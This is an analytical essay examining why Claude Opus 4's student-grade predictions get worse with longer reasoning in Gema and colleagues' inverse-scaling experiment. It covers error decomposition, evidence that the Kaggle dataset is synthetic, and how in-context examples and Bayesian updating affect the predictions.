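| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of predictions with real grades | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Standard deviation of predictions | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Difference of means | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Squared error from level | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Squared error from spread | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Squared error from imperfect correlation | 0.29 | 0.47 |
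| RMSE | 0.55 | 0.94 |

In this example, the last of the three terms contributes only about a third of the increase in squared error. The rest comes from the predictions being further off on average and too spread out.

For the real experiment, Gema and colleagues report the correlation but not the mean or standard deviation of the predictions. Opus 4's correlation fell from 0.30 without reasoning to 0.14 at the largest budget. If the grades had a standard deviation of 0.75, predicting the average grade for everybody would give an RMSE of 0.75. Opus 4's RMSE would then rise only from 0.72 to 0.74 if its predictions had the ideal mean and spread at both budgets, but from 0.77 to 0.84 if their standard deviation stayed at 0.5, because the same spread adds more error when the correlation is weaker.

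Gema and colleagues attribute the inverse scaling to the model's change in focus. That is probably part of the cause, but changes in the level and spread of the predictions may matter as much. A model that looks for problems can find one in almost any record, and might lower its predictions for nearly everyone. It might also give a few students very large penalties, which would increase the spread. The drop from 7.2 to 5 for student 471 is compatible with both.

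If the predictions are just too low, a user can fix them by adding a constant, but no such correction helps if the model ranks the students badly. Anyone with the saved predictions could calculate all three terms. The identity holds exactly for an RMSE calculated over all students together, but level, spread and correlation also affect the average size of the errors.

### Possible causes

One possible cause is that a reasoning model tries to use everything in the prompt. Gema and colleagues observed this in a different task, where models had to count two objects and the prompt also contained irrelevant numbers. They note that considering all the available information may be desirable. It usually is in school mathematics problems, which seldom include a number for no reason. A student's record looks like such a problem, and a model that writes about the features one by one will find some apparent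 relevance in each.

This would explain why the correlations change so much between no thinking and a little thinking, but not why the model predicts 6.7 for student 471 with one budget and 5 with another, because it covers the same seven features both times.

Mentioning a feature does no harm if the model gives it a weight near zero, as Opus 4 apparently did with gender. The errors may come from adjustments that are too large. Words such as "insufficient" and "concerning" indicate that a grade should go down but not by how much, so the model still has to choose a number of grade points. The results for physical activity fit this explanation well, since the predictions move in the right direction but follow exercise too closely. For sleep, the model would be making a large adjustment where almost none is justified.

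Longer reasoning could also make the predictions more random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by asking models the same questions many times, usually at least 30. They split each model's error into bias, the error of its typical answer, and variance, the scatter among its answers. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned longer. Among answers to the same question, the longer half was also less consistent than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Larger reasoning budgets, however, reduced the share of error due to variance.

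Hägele and colleagues tested these models on multiple-choice questions, programming and questions about AI safety, so their results may not carry over to numerical estimates. If they did, we would expect longer traces to worsen predictions more when the length varies by chance than when the researchers raise the budget. On student grades, the reverse happened. Four models got worse in the controlled setup and only two did in the natural one.

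*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) proposes that extra thinking widens the range of a model's outputs. At first this makes a correct answer more likely, but eventually the outputs scatter too widely and accuracy falls. Grade predictions would not get even the initial benefit. If a prediction is a fixed value plus random noise that averages zero, its expected squared error is the squared distance between the fixed value and the real grade, plus the variance of the noise, so more noise always increases the expected error.

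Random variation can't produce the correlations in the table, though it may well contribute to the errors. Noise unrelated to the student's record weakens the correlation with every feature by the same factor. The correlation with study hours fell by about half, from 0.43 to 0.22. If noise were responsible, the correlation with sleep would also have fallen by half, from 0.30 to about 0.15. Instead it rose to 0.57, so Opus 4 must have changed how it uses the features.

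Training might explain why a model reasons in this way. Gema and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to expect complex solutions when they encounter certain keywords or familiar kinds of problem. Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a seemingly minor detail is often essential. A model trained this way has had little reason to learn that one feature can provide most of the useful information and that the rest may be noise. This explanation is speculative, since Gema and colleagues did not train any models.

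A study described by Hu and colleagues may help explain why the correlations level off. It found that reflection during reasoning mostly confirms a model's existing answer and rarely changes it. If Opus 4 forms a story about a student early in its trace, most of the later text may just repeat that story.

Several experiments could distinguish between these explanations:

- Researchers could remove features from the records. If the model received only study hours and its error stopped growing with the budget, the additional features would be to blame.
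- They could move one hour from exercise to sleep in a student's record and ask for a new prediction. If the predicted grade changed by 0.1 points at a small budget and by 0.5 at a large one, the model's adjustments would be growing. Moving an hour keeps the total at 24, which matters because the model checks it.
- They could average many predictions for the same student at the same budget. Averaging removes most of the random variation, so any increase in error that remained would have to come from a change in the typical prediction. The existing three repetitions would allow a rough version of this test.
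- To test the effect of training, they could train two copies of a model, rewarding one for solving problems with definite answers and the other for predicting uncertain outcomes. If only the first got worse with longer reasoning, the choice of training problems would be the likely cause.

### When extra steps amplify an error

Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, analyze a much simpler system, for which they can calculate the exact effect of additional reasoning. The system receives examples, each with several features and an outcome, and has to find the weights that connect the features to the outcome. It starts with every weight at zero. At each step it compares the real outcomes with those its current weights predict, corrects the weights, and carries them into the next step. It learned in training how large a correction to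 make.

With a single weight, this amounts to repeated multiplication. Suppose that the true weight is 1 and that each step corrects the estimate by k times the remaining error. The error is then multiplied by 1 − k at every step. If k is 0.5, the error shrinks from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If k is 2.2, the estimate overshoots further each time, and the error goes from 1 to −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73. With many weights, the same rule becomes

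error after t steps = (I − A × S / α)ᵗ × true weights

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves the weights unchanged, A is the correction learned in training, S summarizes the features in the examples, and α is the number of examples per weight. Extra steps do harm if the matrix in brackets enlarges the error in some direction.

Whether this happens depends on training. A system that has seen too few regression problems learns a correction that is wrong in some directions, and repeating it makes the error grow exponentially. For noiseless data with twice as many examples as weights, Takanami and Pehlevan's formula puts the threshold at 3.5 training problems per weight. Above the threshold, further steps reduce the error. But if the prompt contains fewer examples than there are weights, the error levels off above zero, because the examples don't fully determine the weights.

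A follow-up by Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, examines a system that learns from worked sequences of steps and then continues beyond their length. The system can fail in two ways. Errors may accumulate, with each step adding a similar mistake that later steps don't correct. After ten steps, the error is then about ten times as large as after one, and the squared error about a hundred times as large. Or errors may amplify, with each step multiplying the existing error, so that the squared error grows exponentially.

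The theory of amplification may not apply to student 471, for whom a concern about exhaustion grows into a penalty of more than two points. The theory describes small attention networks, a basic component of language models, working on artificial data, and each of their reasoning steps is a list of weights rather than a sentence. The zero-shot grade prompt also contains no examples. In the theory, a system without examples has nothing to compare its weights with, so its estimate stays where it started no matter how many steps it takes.

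Opus 4's correlations barely change beyond a budget of 2,048 tokens, whereas amplification should also make the damage keep growing as the reasoning gets longer. The correlations may level off partly because the model's traces don't grow in proportion to the budget.

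## Are the features really uninformative, and is the prior really sensible?

Claude Opus 4 based its story about student 471's exhaustion on his nine hours of exercise a day. Someone may have calculated that number by subtracting the hours he spent on other activities from 24, in which case it isn't evidence of how tired he was. Whether exercise, sleep and stress deserve any weight depends on the table his record comes from. According to the table's description on Kaggle, 2,000 students in Lisbon supplied the records through a Google Form, but there are good reasons to doubt that.

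### Where the records come from

An older version of the table has been on Kaggle since 2024. It has a grade point average (GPA) on a four-point scale instead of a grade out of ten, and no column for gender. *Project proposal*, a student's plan for analysing this version, repeats its original description. That description matches the Lisbon one in the number of students, the Google Form and the academic year, but according to it the form went mainly to students in India and other South Asian countries. Shen, in *An Analysis to the Relationship Between Students’ GPA and Lifestyles* (2025), also refers to Indian universities. *Linear Regression Analysis of the Impact of Lifestyle Factors on Academic Performance* (2025), a student project, places what are probably the same 2,000 students in India and Southeast Asia.

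The two versions almost certainly contain the same records. *Delving Academic Performance and Stress Among Students*, a preprint that uses the version with GPA, reports a correlation of 0.73 between GPA and study hours, and high stress in 51.5 percent of students. Gema and colleagues report the same correlation between grades and study hours. *Midterm Project*, a statistics presentation on the version with grades, counts 1,029 highly stressed students out of 2,000, the same share.

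The grades also look like GPAs multiplied by 2.5. Student 471's grade of 7.3 is 2.5 times 2.92. The other five grades in the printed examples (7.78, 8.4, 9.28 and two of 8.98) also equal a two-decimal GPA multiplied by 2.5 and rounded, although only four in ten possible grades do. So someone seems to have converted the GPAs, added a gender for each student and changed the location. A ten-point scale would also be unusual in Lisbon, because Portuguese universities normally grade from 0 to 20.

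### Did a program generate the students?

The five activities in each record leave out lectures, meals, travel and paid work. Yet they add up to exactly 24 hours in the four records that Gema and colleagues print in full, in a fifth that Opus 4 copied into a reasoning trace, and in four more that Shen prints.

A real survey could produce this if the form asked students to divide their whole day among five categories. The spread of the answers is harder to explain. In Shen's summary, study hours run from 5 to 10, and the quartiles, which divide the students into four equal groups, are 6.3, 7.4 and 8.7. Numbers spread evenly between 5 and 10 would have quartiles of 6.25, 7.5 and 8.75. Sleep also runs from 5 to 10, with quartiles of 6.2, 7.5 and 8.8, and extracurricular activities run from 0 to 4, with quartiles of exactly 1, 2 and 3. Real habits tend to cluster around typical values, with a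 few people reporting extreme ones, but none of the 2,000 students here studies for less than five hours a day.

Exercise is the exception. It ranges from 0 to 13 hours with a long upper tail, as we would expect if someone had calculated it by subtracting the other four activities from 24. If those four were drawn uniformly, they would average 20 hours in total and leave 4 for exercise, which is close to the actual median of 4.1.

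The stress levels don't look like students' own answers either. The Kaggle description of the Lisbon version says stress is derived from study and sleep hours but doesn't give the rule. Gema and colleagues paraphrase this description in their few-shot prompt but leave out the sentence about stress.

In *Healthy habits, healthy minds?*, Karagozlu, Jazayeri and Adalier (2026) trained several machine learning models to predict stress from the five activities in the GPA version. With low, moderate and high stress coded as 0, 1 and 2, their best model was off by only 0.016 on average. The stress it predicted rose at about six and eight hours of study, and jumped when sleep fell below six hours. Two of the models in *Delving Academic Performance and Stress Among Students* predicted the stress category with 100 percent accuracy. Nobody could predict how stressed people feel this accurately from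 five activities alone.

These results suggest that stress is high if a student studies for more than eight hours or sleeps for less than six, low if the student studies for less than six hours and sleeps for at least six, and moderate otherwise. This rule fits all ten students for whom Shen or Gema and colleagues print study hours, sleep and stress level.

A short program could then produce a very similar table:

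1. Draw study and sleep evenly between 5 and 10 hours, extracurricular activities between 0 and 4, and socializing between 0 and 6, all independently.
2. Subtract the four numbers from 24 to get the hours of exercise.
3. Assign the stress level with the rule above.
4. Calculate GPA as 2 + 0.15 × study hours + random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and multiply it by 2.5 to get the grade.

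The table compares the averages this recipe implies with those in *Midterm Project*. The calculation leaves out redraws, which the program would need in about one case in eleven because the first four activities would exceed 24 hours.

| | Low stress | Moderate stress | High stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students, data | 14.9% | 33.7% | 51.5% |
| Share of students, recipe | 16% | 32% | 52% |
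| Mean study hours, data | 5.47 | 6.97 | 8.39 |
| Mean study hours, recipe | 5.50 | 7.00 | 8.42 |
| Mean sleep hours, data | 8.06 | 7.95 | 7.05 |
| Mean sleep hours, recipe | 8.00 | 8.00 | 7.04 |
| Mean grade, data | 7.04 | 7.56 | 8.15 |
| Mean grade, recipe | 7.06 | 7.63 | 8.16 |
| Standard deviation of grades, data | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Standard deviation of grades, recipe | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

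The three numbers in the GPA formula are round values that suit the data, so the close match in mean grades is partly by design. But nothing in the recipe was tuned to match the share of students in each stress group, their average sleep or the larger spread of grades in the high-stress group. Grades vary more in that group because it includes both students who study a lot and students who sleep little without studying a lot.

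This evidence is circumstantial, and only the person who made the original table could confirm that a program generated the records. They could conceivably be real answers, heavily rescaled, but a program is a much simpler explanation. If that explanation is right, the habits and grades don't describe real students.

### Stress and exercise stand in for study

Under the rule above, everyone who studies for more than eight hours a day has high stress, so stress rises with study hours. In *Midterm Project*, students with high stress study 2.92 hours more than students with low stress, and their grades are 1.11 points higher. Across all 2,000 students, grades rise by 0.385 points for each hour of study, so the difference in study hours alone would produce a gap of 1.12 points, enough to account for the whole difference in grades.

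A model that lowers a student's predicted grade because of stress relies on a reasonable assumption about people. But in this table, "high stress" mostly means that the student studies a lot.

Exercise works in the opposite direction. If it is the remainder, then an extra hour of exercise must come out of the other four activities. On average, each activity gives up time in proportion to its variance, and for even draws the variance is proportional to the square of the range. The share that comes out of study is

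5² / (5² + 5² + 4² + 6²) = 25 / 102 ≈ 0.25

So students who exercise for an hour more study for about a quarter of an hour less, which should lower their grades by about 0.10 points. Grades in the full table do fall by 0.10 points per hour of exercise. The same reasoning gives a correlation between exercise and grades of

−√(25 / 102) × 0.73 ≈ −0.36

Gema and colleagues report a correlation between exercise and grades of −0.36, exactly as predicted. Redrawing any day that exceeded 24 hours would slightly weaken the predicted correlation, so the exact match is partly luck. But students who exercise a lot could get lower grades without fatigue playing any part.

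Shen's regression supports the same conclusion once we allow for the fixed total. Shen fitted GPA to all the features at once and found weights of 0.124 per hour of study, −0.038 for extracurricular activities, −0.030 for sleep, and −0.028 each for socializing and exercise. If the hours always add up to 24, the negative weights don't by themselves show that sleep and the other three activities do harm, because the weights are not unique. Adding the same amount to all five and subtracting 24 times that amount from the baseline leaves every prediction the same.

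Adding 0.030 to each weight gives 0.154 for study, −0.008 for extracurricular activities, 0.000 for sleep, and 0.002 each for socializing and exercise. On the ten-point scale, 0.154 is 0.385 points per hour, the same slope as for study hours alone. Shen's weights for the three stress levels differ by less than 0.03 GPA points. All the features together explain 55 percent of the variation in GPA, and study hours alone explain 53 percent.

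Whether stress is informative depends on what else the forecaster knows. Someone who knows only a student's stress level can predict the average grade for that level, which gives an RMSE of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for predicting the overall average for every student. Someone who already knows the student's study hours gains almost nothing from stress or exercise. Sleep barely helps in either case.

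A straight line based on study hours alone predicts a grade of 7.3 for student 471, which is his actual grade. The line would usually be less accurate, but here it didn't need to account for his nine hours of exercise.

### How accurate could the predictions be?

The variation reported in *Midterm Project* implies that grades have a standard deviation of 0.75 around a mean of 7.79, so predicting the mean for every student has an RMSE of 0.75. Fitting a straight line to study hours multiplies this error by √(1 − 0.73²), or 0.68, which lowers it to 0.51.

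Gema and colleagues report mean absolute errors, which are smaller than RMSEs. If errors roughly follow a bell curve and average zero, their mean absolute error is about 80 percent of the RMSE. The table uses this approximation for the three simple forecasts.

| Forecast | RMSE | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 for every student | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| The mean, 7.79, for every student | 0.75 | 0.60 |
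| Straight line on study hours | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Best model of Karagozlu and colleagues, all five activities | not reported | 0.44 |
| Claude and OpenAI models, with and without examples | not reported | about 0.5 to 0.9 |

Karagozlu and colleagues report an error of 0.176 GPA points, which the table converts to the ten-point scale. Their model had four more inputs than the straight line and could fit curves, but it was no more accurate. This again suggests that study hours contain nearly all the available information.

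The range for the Claude and OpenAI models comes from the axes of the graphs, and their zero-shot errors lie towards the upper end. An error above 0.60 is worse than predicting the average grade for every student. That comparison is a little unfair to a model with a zero-shot prompt, because it has to guess the average. Guessing 7 for everyone would give an error of 0.90, and guessing 7.5 would give about 0.64. So a language model could perform at the level shown on the graphs without learning anything from the students' habits.

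This also makes "reasonable prior" a generous description of where Opus 4 starts. Without reasoning, the correlation between its predictions and the real grades is 0.30, so they account for 9 percent of the variation, and reasoning made them worse. Ranking the students by study hours would account for 53 percent.

### Would the same weights suit real students?

Gema and colleagues call study hours the most reasonable feature to rely on, but a correlation of 0.73 is very high for a single habit. In their review of earlier research, Karagozlu and colleagues write that how students study matters more than how long. For example, active methods such as self-testing are associated with higher exam scores, and distraction with lower ones. Two real students who each study seven hours a day may therefore get quite different results. Students who find a course difficult may also study longer to keep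 up, which would weaken the correlation between study hours and grades.

A meta-analysis by Credé and Kuncel (2008) of 344 samples, covering 72,431 college students, found that measures of study habits, skills and attitudes predict grades about as well as admissions tests and earlier grades do. Motivation and study skills had the strongest relationships with grades, and students who were more anxious about academic work tended to have lower grades. Most of these measures are questionnaire scores rather than hours, so the results can't be compared directly with 0.73. Stress and anxiety are not identical, but the anxiety result is some evidence for predicting that stressed students will do somewhat worse. A model that predicts this scores worse on the Kaggle table.

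Okano and colleagues (2019) gave activity trackers to 100 students in an introductory chemistry class, and 88 completed the study. Students who slept longer, better and more regularly had higher grades. Together, the sleep measures accounted for nearly 25 percent of the variation in grades, equivalent to a combined correlation of about 0.5. Test scores were related to sleep over the preceding week and month, but not to sleep the night before. The study covers a single class and can't show that sleep caused the better grades. Still, sleep accounted for far more of the variation in grades than it does in the Kaggle table, where it accounts for almost none.

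So when Opus 4 gives more weight to sleep, it may be moving towards what is true of real students and away from an artificial table. At the largest reasoning budget, its weights would be right for a population in which sleep predicts grades 2.6 times as strongly as study hours do. This is because the best possible linear weights give predictions that correlate with each feature in proportion to that feature's correlation with the real grades, and Opus 4's predictions have a correlation of 0.57 with sleep and 0.22 with study hours.

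Even if reported hours of sleep were as informative as all of Okano and colleagues' tracker measurements, study hours would need a correlation with grades of only about 0.19. A correlation that low may hold for some groups of students, but the record gives only hours slept, not sleep quality or regularity, so reported hours would probably predict grades less well than the tracker measurements do. Without reasoning, the ratio is 0.7, which seems a more plausible guess about students in general. Opus 4 may well have started from a fairly sensible prior and then moved too far towards sleep.

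The defence is also weaker for exercise. With reasoning, Opus 4's predictions follow exercise almost as closely as they follow sleep. When Opus 4 added up student 471's hours, it concluded that a total of exactly 24 "makes sense for a full day". But those hours include no lectures or meals, which is implausible for a real student, and the exact total was a clue that exercise might be just the time left over from the other activities.

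Even if a program generated every record, the change in Opus 4's predictions is real, because the researchers gave the model the same 500 records at each budget. Its errors on this table also grew. But we can't tell from this table whether longer reasoning worsens the model's beliefs about students in general, since the grades may depend only on study hours and noise. Testing that would require records of real students, with grades from a university's own files and preferably with measured sleep. If Opus 4 also became less accurate on those records, we could no longer excuse its errors on the grounds that it was drawing on knowledge of real students.

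## Why do examples in the prompt help, and when do they fail?

When Gema and colleagues included 8 or 16 other students and their grades in the prompt, all nine models made smaller errors. For eight of them, reasoning length also no longer made much difference, with the error changing by less than 0.05 points between short and long traces in both the controlled and the natural setup.

With 16 examples in the prompt, Opus 4's predictions followed study hours more closely at every reasoning budget. They also followed the weakly predictive features less.

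The exception is o3-mini, which still got worse with longer reasoning in the controlled, natural and cautioned setups. In one part of the appendix and in two captions, Gema and colleagues write that examples remove the effect for every model. But in their summary of trends, which applies their numerical rule, they list o3-mini as getting worse, and when comparing the three setups they identify it as the exception. These specific statements about o3-mini are more credible than the general ones.

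### A near match for student 1308

Gema and colleagues include one few-shot example, in which Opus 4 predicts the grade of student 1308. The table compares her with the three students in the prompt that the model listed as most similar to her when it had no thinking budget.

| | Student 1308 | Student 1963 | Student 1624 | Student 427 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study hours | 9.5 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
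| Sleep hours | 5.4 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Stress | High | High | High | High |
| Grade | 8.98 (hidden from the model) | 8.98 | 9.28 | 8.4 |

Student 1963 is also a woman and socializes for nearly as long, though she exercises for almost two hours more. Without a thinking budget, Opus 4 predicted 8.7, writing in its visible answer that short sleep and very little exercise would keep student 1308 slightly below the best students. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it called student 1963 "remarkably similar" and predicted 8.9. The paper labels the longer response incorrect, but its prediction is off by only 0.08 points, compared with 0.28 for the shorter one.

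The model still relied partly on its prior. It lowered student 1308's grade for exercising too little, although it had lowered student 471's for exercising too much, and it treated sleep as a concern in both cases. But the penalty for student 471 was more than two points at the largest budget, while the penalty for student 1308 was about a tenth of a point, probably because the model could start from a similar student's grade. It also identified high stress as common among students with high grades. Without examples, its reasoning led it to predict slightly lower grades for stressed students.

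Copying student 1963's grade would have given exactly the right answer for student 1308, but only by luck. The straight line based on study hours predicts 8.57 for student 1308 and 8.53 for student 1963, and both scored about 0.4 points above their predictions. The grades of two students with the same study hours usually differ more than these two did. If grades scatter around the line with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two such grades has a standard deviation of √2 × s. In this table s is 0.51, so copying has an RMSE of about 0.72, hardly better than the 0.75 from predicting the average grade for everyone. Averaging the grades of three students with the same study hours would lower the RMSE to 0.59.

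Language models seem to predict from near matches in some other tasks. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 tables of labelled examples and asked it to classify new cases. When the cases had two features, the model's answer matched the label of the closest example 91 percent of the time. As the researchers added features, the model became less accurate, while eight standard statistical methods stayed level or improved. Garnelo's company builds models specifically for tables, so this result suits its business.

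That decline may not apply to the student records. Garnelo and Czarnecki randomly mixed the original features, which spread the useful information across all the columns. In the student table, study hours contain nearly all of it. When one column contained the answer, the model could find it among as many as 60 others and copy it.

They also asked the model to explain the rule behind its predictions in 20 tasks with two features. In 14 of them the stated rule did not match the data, though in four of those 14 the predictions were largely right. So we can't be sure that Opus 4 used student 1963's grade in the way its reasoning trace suggests.

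### How much can 16 students reveal?

The examples show a model what grades are typical and how much they vary. They also give evidence of how much weight each feature should get, and sometimes include a close match to the case being graded. A small sample is much more informative about some of these than others.

Even a few examples give a fairly good estimate of the average grade. The average of 8 grades is typically off from the true average by 0.75 / √8, or 0.27 points, and the average of 16 by 0.19. A model that used 7 as the average would be off by 0.79.

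Correlations are much harder to estimate. The standard method converts a correlation r into

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3) for n students. A correlation of 0.73 becomes a z of 0.93. With 16 students the standard error is 0.28, so the 95 percent interval for z runs from 0.39 to 1.47, which corresponds to correlations from 0.37 to 0.90. With 8 students, the interval for the correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.95. Eight students whose grades correlate at 0.73 with their study hours are therefore almost compatible with study hours not mattering at all.

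But rough estimates of the correlations may be enough if they show that study matters more than sleep, and the examples usually show that. If we treat the two sample correlations as independent, sleep would look like the better predictor in about one in fifty random sets of 16 students and about one in seven sets of 8.

The next table gives estimates of the mean absolute error for several simple ways to use the examples. The estimates assume that grades depend on study hours and noise, as they seem to in this dataset, and that the features follow bell curves. The actual features are spread more evenly, so the numbers are approximate.

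| Method | 8 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the average grade of the examples | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Copy a student with the same study hours | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Fit a straight line to study hours | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Fit a formula to four activities | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The formula leaves out exercise because the other four activities determine it.

Predicting 7 for every student gives an error of 0.90, so a model could improve a lot just by learning the average grade. That probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because with examples the errors of the Claude and OpenAI models are towards the lower end of their range, near 0.5. To get an error that low, a model has to make some use of the records.

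The last row of the table suggests one way longer reasoning could do harm even with examples. Eight students aren't enough to estimate four weights, so a model that tries to explain every difference between the students can do worse than one that ignores the records. Perhaps o3-mini does this when it reasons for longer. If so, its accuracy should fall faster with 8 examples than with 16.

Unlike the printed zero-shot prompt, the printed few-shot prompt also describes the dataset. Some of the improvement could therefore come from information about who the students are, but probably not much, because the description doesn't mention typical grades.

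### How models combine a prior with examples

A Bayesian forecaster would not discard its prior after seeing 16 students. Its new estimate is an average of the prior and the examples, in which the examples' share is

(prior's standard deviation)² / ((prior's standard deviation)² + (examples' standard error)²)

Suppose a model's prior is that the average grade is 7, give or take 1, and that an hour of study is worth 0.3 points, give or take 0.1. After 8 examples, about 93 percent of its estimate of the average grade comes from the examples, but only about 38 percent of its weight for study comes from them. After 16 examples, the shares are about 97 percent for the average grade and 55 percent for the study weight. So the examples almost completely determine the level of the predictions, while a sensible prior still contributes much of the weights.

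Language models seem to do something similar. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that models often start with biased priors about random events such as coin flips, then update on examples in a roughly Bayesian way. Most of the remaining errors come from the priors rather than faulty updating. This fits the results on student grades, where the models did badly without examples and improved with only eight.

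*Variable names provide priors* (2026) examines models' predictions when the examples contradict what the variable names suggest. With more contradictory examples, predictions moved away from the prior and towards the examples. The researchers fitted a Bayesian forecaster to results with up to five contradictory examples, then used it to predict how much weight the prior would keep with 8, 12, 16 and 20. For four of the five models, the correlation between predicted and observed weights was between 0.87 and 0.997. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because predicted and observed weights that both fall steadily will correlate strongly even if the predictions are always too high.

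Feature names matter most when there are few examples. Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 predict medical insurance costs, used car prices, and Indian students' chances of admission to graduate programs. Some prompts replaced the feature names with labels such as "Feature 1". With 10 examples, the models generally predicted much better when given the real names, and usually beat two standard statistical methods. With 100 examples, the names made little difference. For the admission chances, they hardly helped at all.

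Earlier research showed that models can learn a formula from numbers alone. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave 12 language models 50 examples from artificial datasets. On a dataset where only one of three features affected the outcome, Claude 3 Opus had a mean absolute error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for linear regression and 2.26 for GPT-4. So at least one model of that generation could ignore uninformative features when it had good examples.

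Student grades are noisy, so they are much harder to predict than the outcomes in that dataset. Those outcomes followed an exact linear formula, which four examples could have been enough to work out. Nafar and colleagues also question the results of Vacareanu and colleagues on more complicated formulas, arguing that the models may have seen those formulas, or close approximations, during training.

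These studies mostly measured what models learn from examples when they don't write out their reasoning. Vacareanu and colleagues told the models to output only a number. The single-feature prompt in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), which includes up to 49 examples, has the same instruction. The results therefore don't show whether longer reasoning would have improved or worsened the predictions.

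*The Curse of CoT* (2025) compares written reasoning with direct answers in tasks where a model has to infer a pattern from examples. Direct answers were consistently better. The paper's explanation is that models are bad at putting the pattern into words, and that writing out their reasoning also makes them worse at applying a pattern they have recognized but not stated.

With examples in the prompt, longer reasoning about student grades neither improved nor worsened the predictions of eight of the nine models. Pattern tasks may differ because a mistake in reasoning can cause a larger error. A model that states the wrong rule in a pattern task can get the answer completely wrong, but one that starts from a similar student's grade and misjudges the effect of sleep may be off by only a tenth of a point.

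### Examples from the wrong group

Examples can also mislead a model. Gema and colleagues tested this with a version of the task based on Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in a whole population reverses within each of its groups. The correlation between study hours and grades is 0.63 across all students but about −0.96 within each group, so students who study more than others in their group tend to get lower grades.

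The average error was 0.2 to 0.25 points when the examples came from the same group as the test student, 0.5 to 0.65 when they came from several groups, and 1.2 to 1.5 when they all came from a different group. Reasoning length made no noticeable difference in any of these conditions, even though the traces ranged from about 100 to 20,000 tokens.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose students in one group study for about 6 hours and have an average grade of 7. In another group, they study for about 8 hours and average 9. Within both groups, each additional hour goes with a grade half a point lower. From examples of the first group, a model could learn the rule

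predicted grade = 7 − 0.5 × (study hours − 6)

For a student in the second group who studies for 8 hours, this rule predicts 6, which is three points too low. The weight of −0.5 is correct for both groups, but the baseline is wrong for the second. A model that ignored study hours and predicted 7 would be off by only two points, so learning the correct weight makes this prediction worse.

More reasoning can't supply the missing baseline. If the prompt doesn't show that the student belongs to another group, the model has only indirect clues. Her study hours may lie outside the range of the examples, and it may seem odd that more study goes with lower grades. A cautious forecaster could therefore distrust the examples and go back to assuming that study helps. At 0.3 points per hour, that forecaster would predict 7.6 for the student above and be off by 1.4 points instead of 3.

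But the same caution would make predictions worse when the examples come from the right group, because the odd relationship is then real. The examples look equally odd in both cases, so a model can't reliably tell whether to trust them, however long it reasons. A user who knows where the examples come from can choose ones that resemble the person being predicted. It also makes sense to put them in random order, because Nafar and colleagues found that sorting the examples from lowest to highest outcome raised the average prediction, and the reverse order lowered it.

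### Separating the possible causes

Several controls could show which information in the examples keeps longer reasoning from making predictions worse. Each would use the same test students and the full range of reasoning budgets.

| Prompt | Usual grade and spread | Weights of features | Close matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the dataset only | No | No | No |
| Description, average grade and standard deviation | Yes | No | No |
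| 16 students with shuffled grades | Yes | No | No |
| 16 students without close matches | Yes | Yes | No |
| 16 students, as in the experiment | Yes | Yes | Often |

If errors stayed flat as reasoning got longer when the prompt contained only the average and standard deviation, then knowing what grades are normal would be enough to avoid the harm, without examples. Nafar and colleagues used a prompt like this, with no examples, for their three datasets. For admission chances, most predictions were no better than giving everyone the average. Accuracy was about the same when they asked the models to explain their reasoning before estimating. This hints that reasoning may do little harm once a model knows the usual level, but the models were older and didn't write long reasoning traces.

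Shuffling the grades among the 16 students would keep their average and spread but break the connection between habits and grades. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the same method in language tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, to make the examples uninformative. With only 16 students, though, shuffled grades can easily correlate with a feature by chance. 95 percent of these correlations lie between about −0.5 and 0.5, so researchers should reshuffle the grades for every test student.

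Shuffled grades might also do more harm than having no examples. When Nafar and colleagues replaced the outcomes with random numbers that had a realistic average and spread, the models did worse than with any other prompt, and their errors grew with the number of examples. It would therefore be more useful to compare how the error changes with the reasoning budget than to compare its size.

To exclude close matches, researchers could leave out examples whose study hours are within one hour of the test student's. They would have to keep some examples of students who study more and some of students who study less. Otherwise, the prompt for a student who studies 9.5 hours would only include examples with fewer study hours, and usually lower grades. Testing only students who study between 6.5 and 8.5 hours would avoid this problem.

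A simpler test would change one grade in the original prompt. If student 1963's grade were 6.98 instead of 8.98, a model that copied it would lower its prediction for student 1308 by 2 points. A model that averaged the three similar students would lower it by about 0.7, and one that fitted a line to the study hours and grades of all 16 would lower it by about 0.4. Repeating this at every budget would show whether longer reasoning makes the model rely more on the near match or less.

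## Does longer reasoning harm other estimates and predictions?

The evidence on student grades comes from one table and from nine models released in the first half of 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released better models since. A search of preprints turned up no rerun of Grades Regression on these newer models, although the documents that companies publish with new models may contain one. It is therefore unclear whether current models also shift from relying on study hours to relying on sleep when they reason longer.

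Some later papers cite Gema and colleagues but study a different problem. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), for example, reports that extra reasoning soon helps little on questions that depend on factual knowledge. A model that can't recall a fact gains little by thinking about it for longer. The same may be true when a model can't recall how sleep affects grades, but answering a factual question doesn't involve weighting features.

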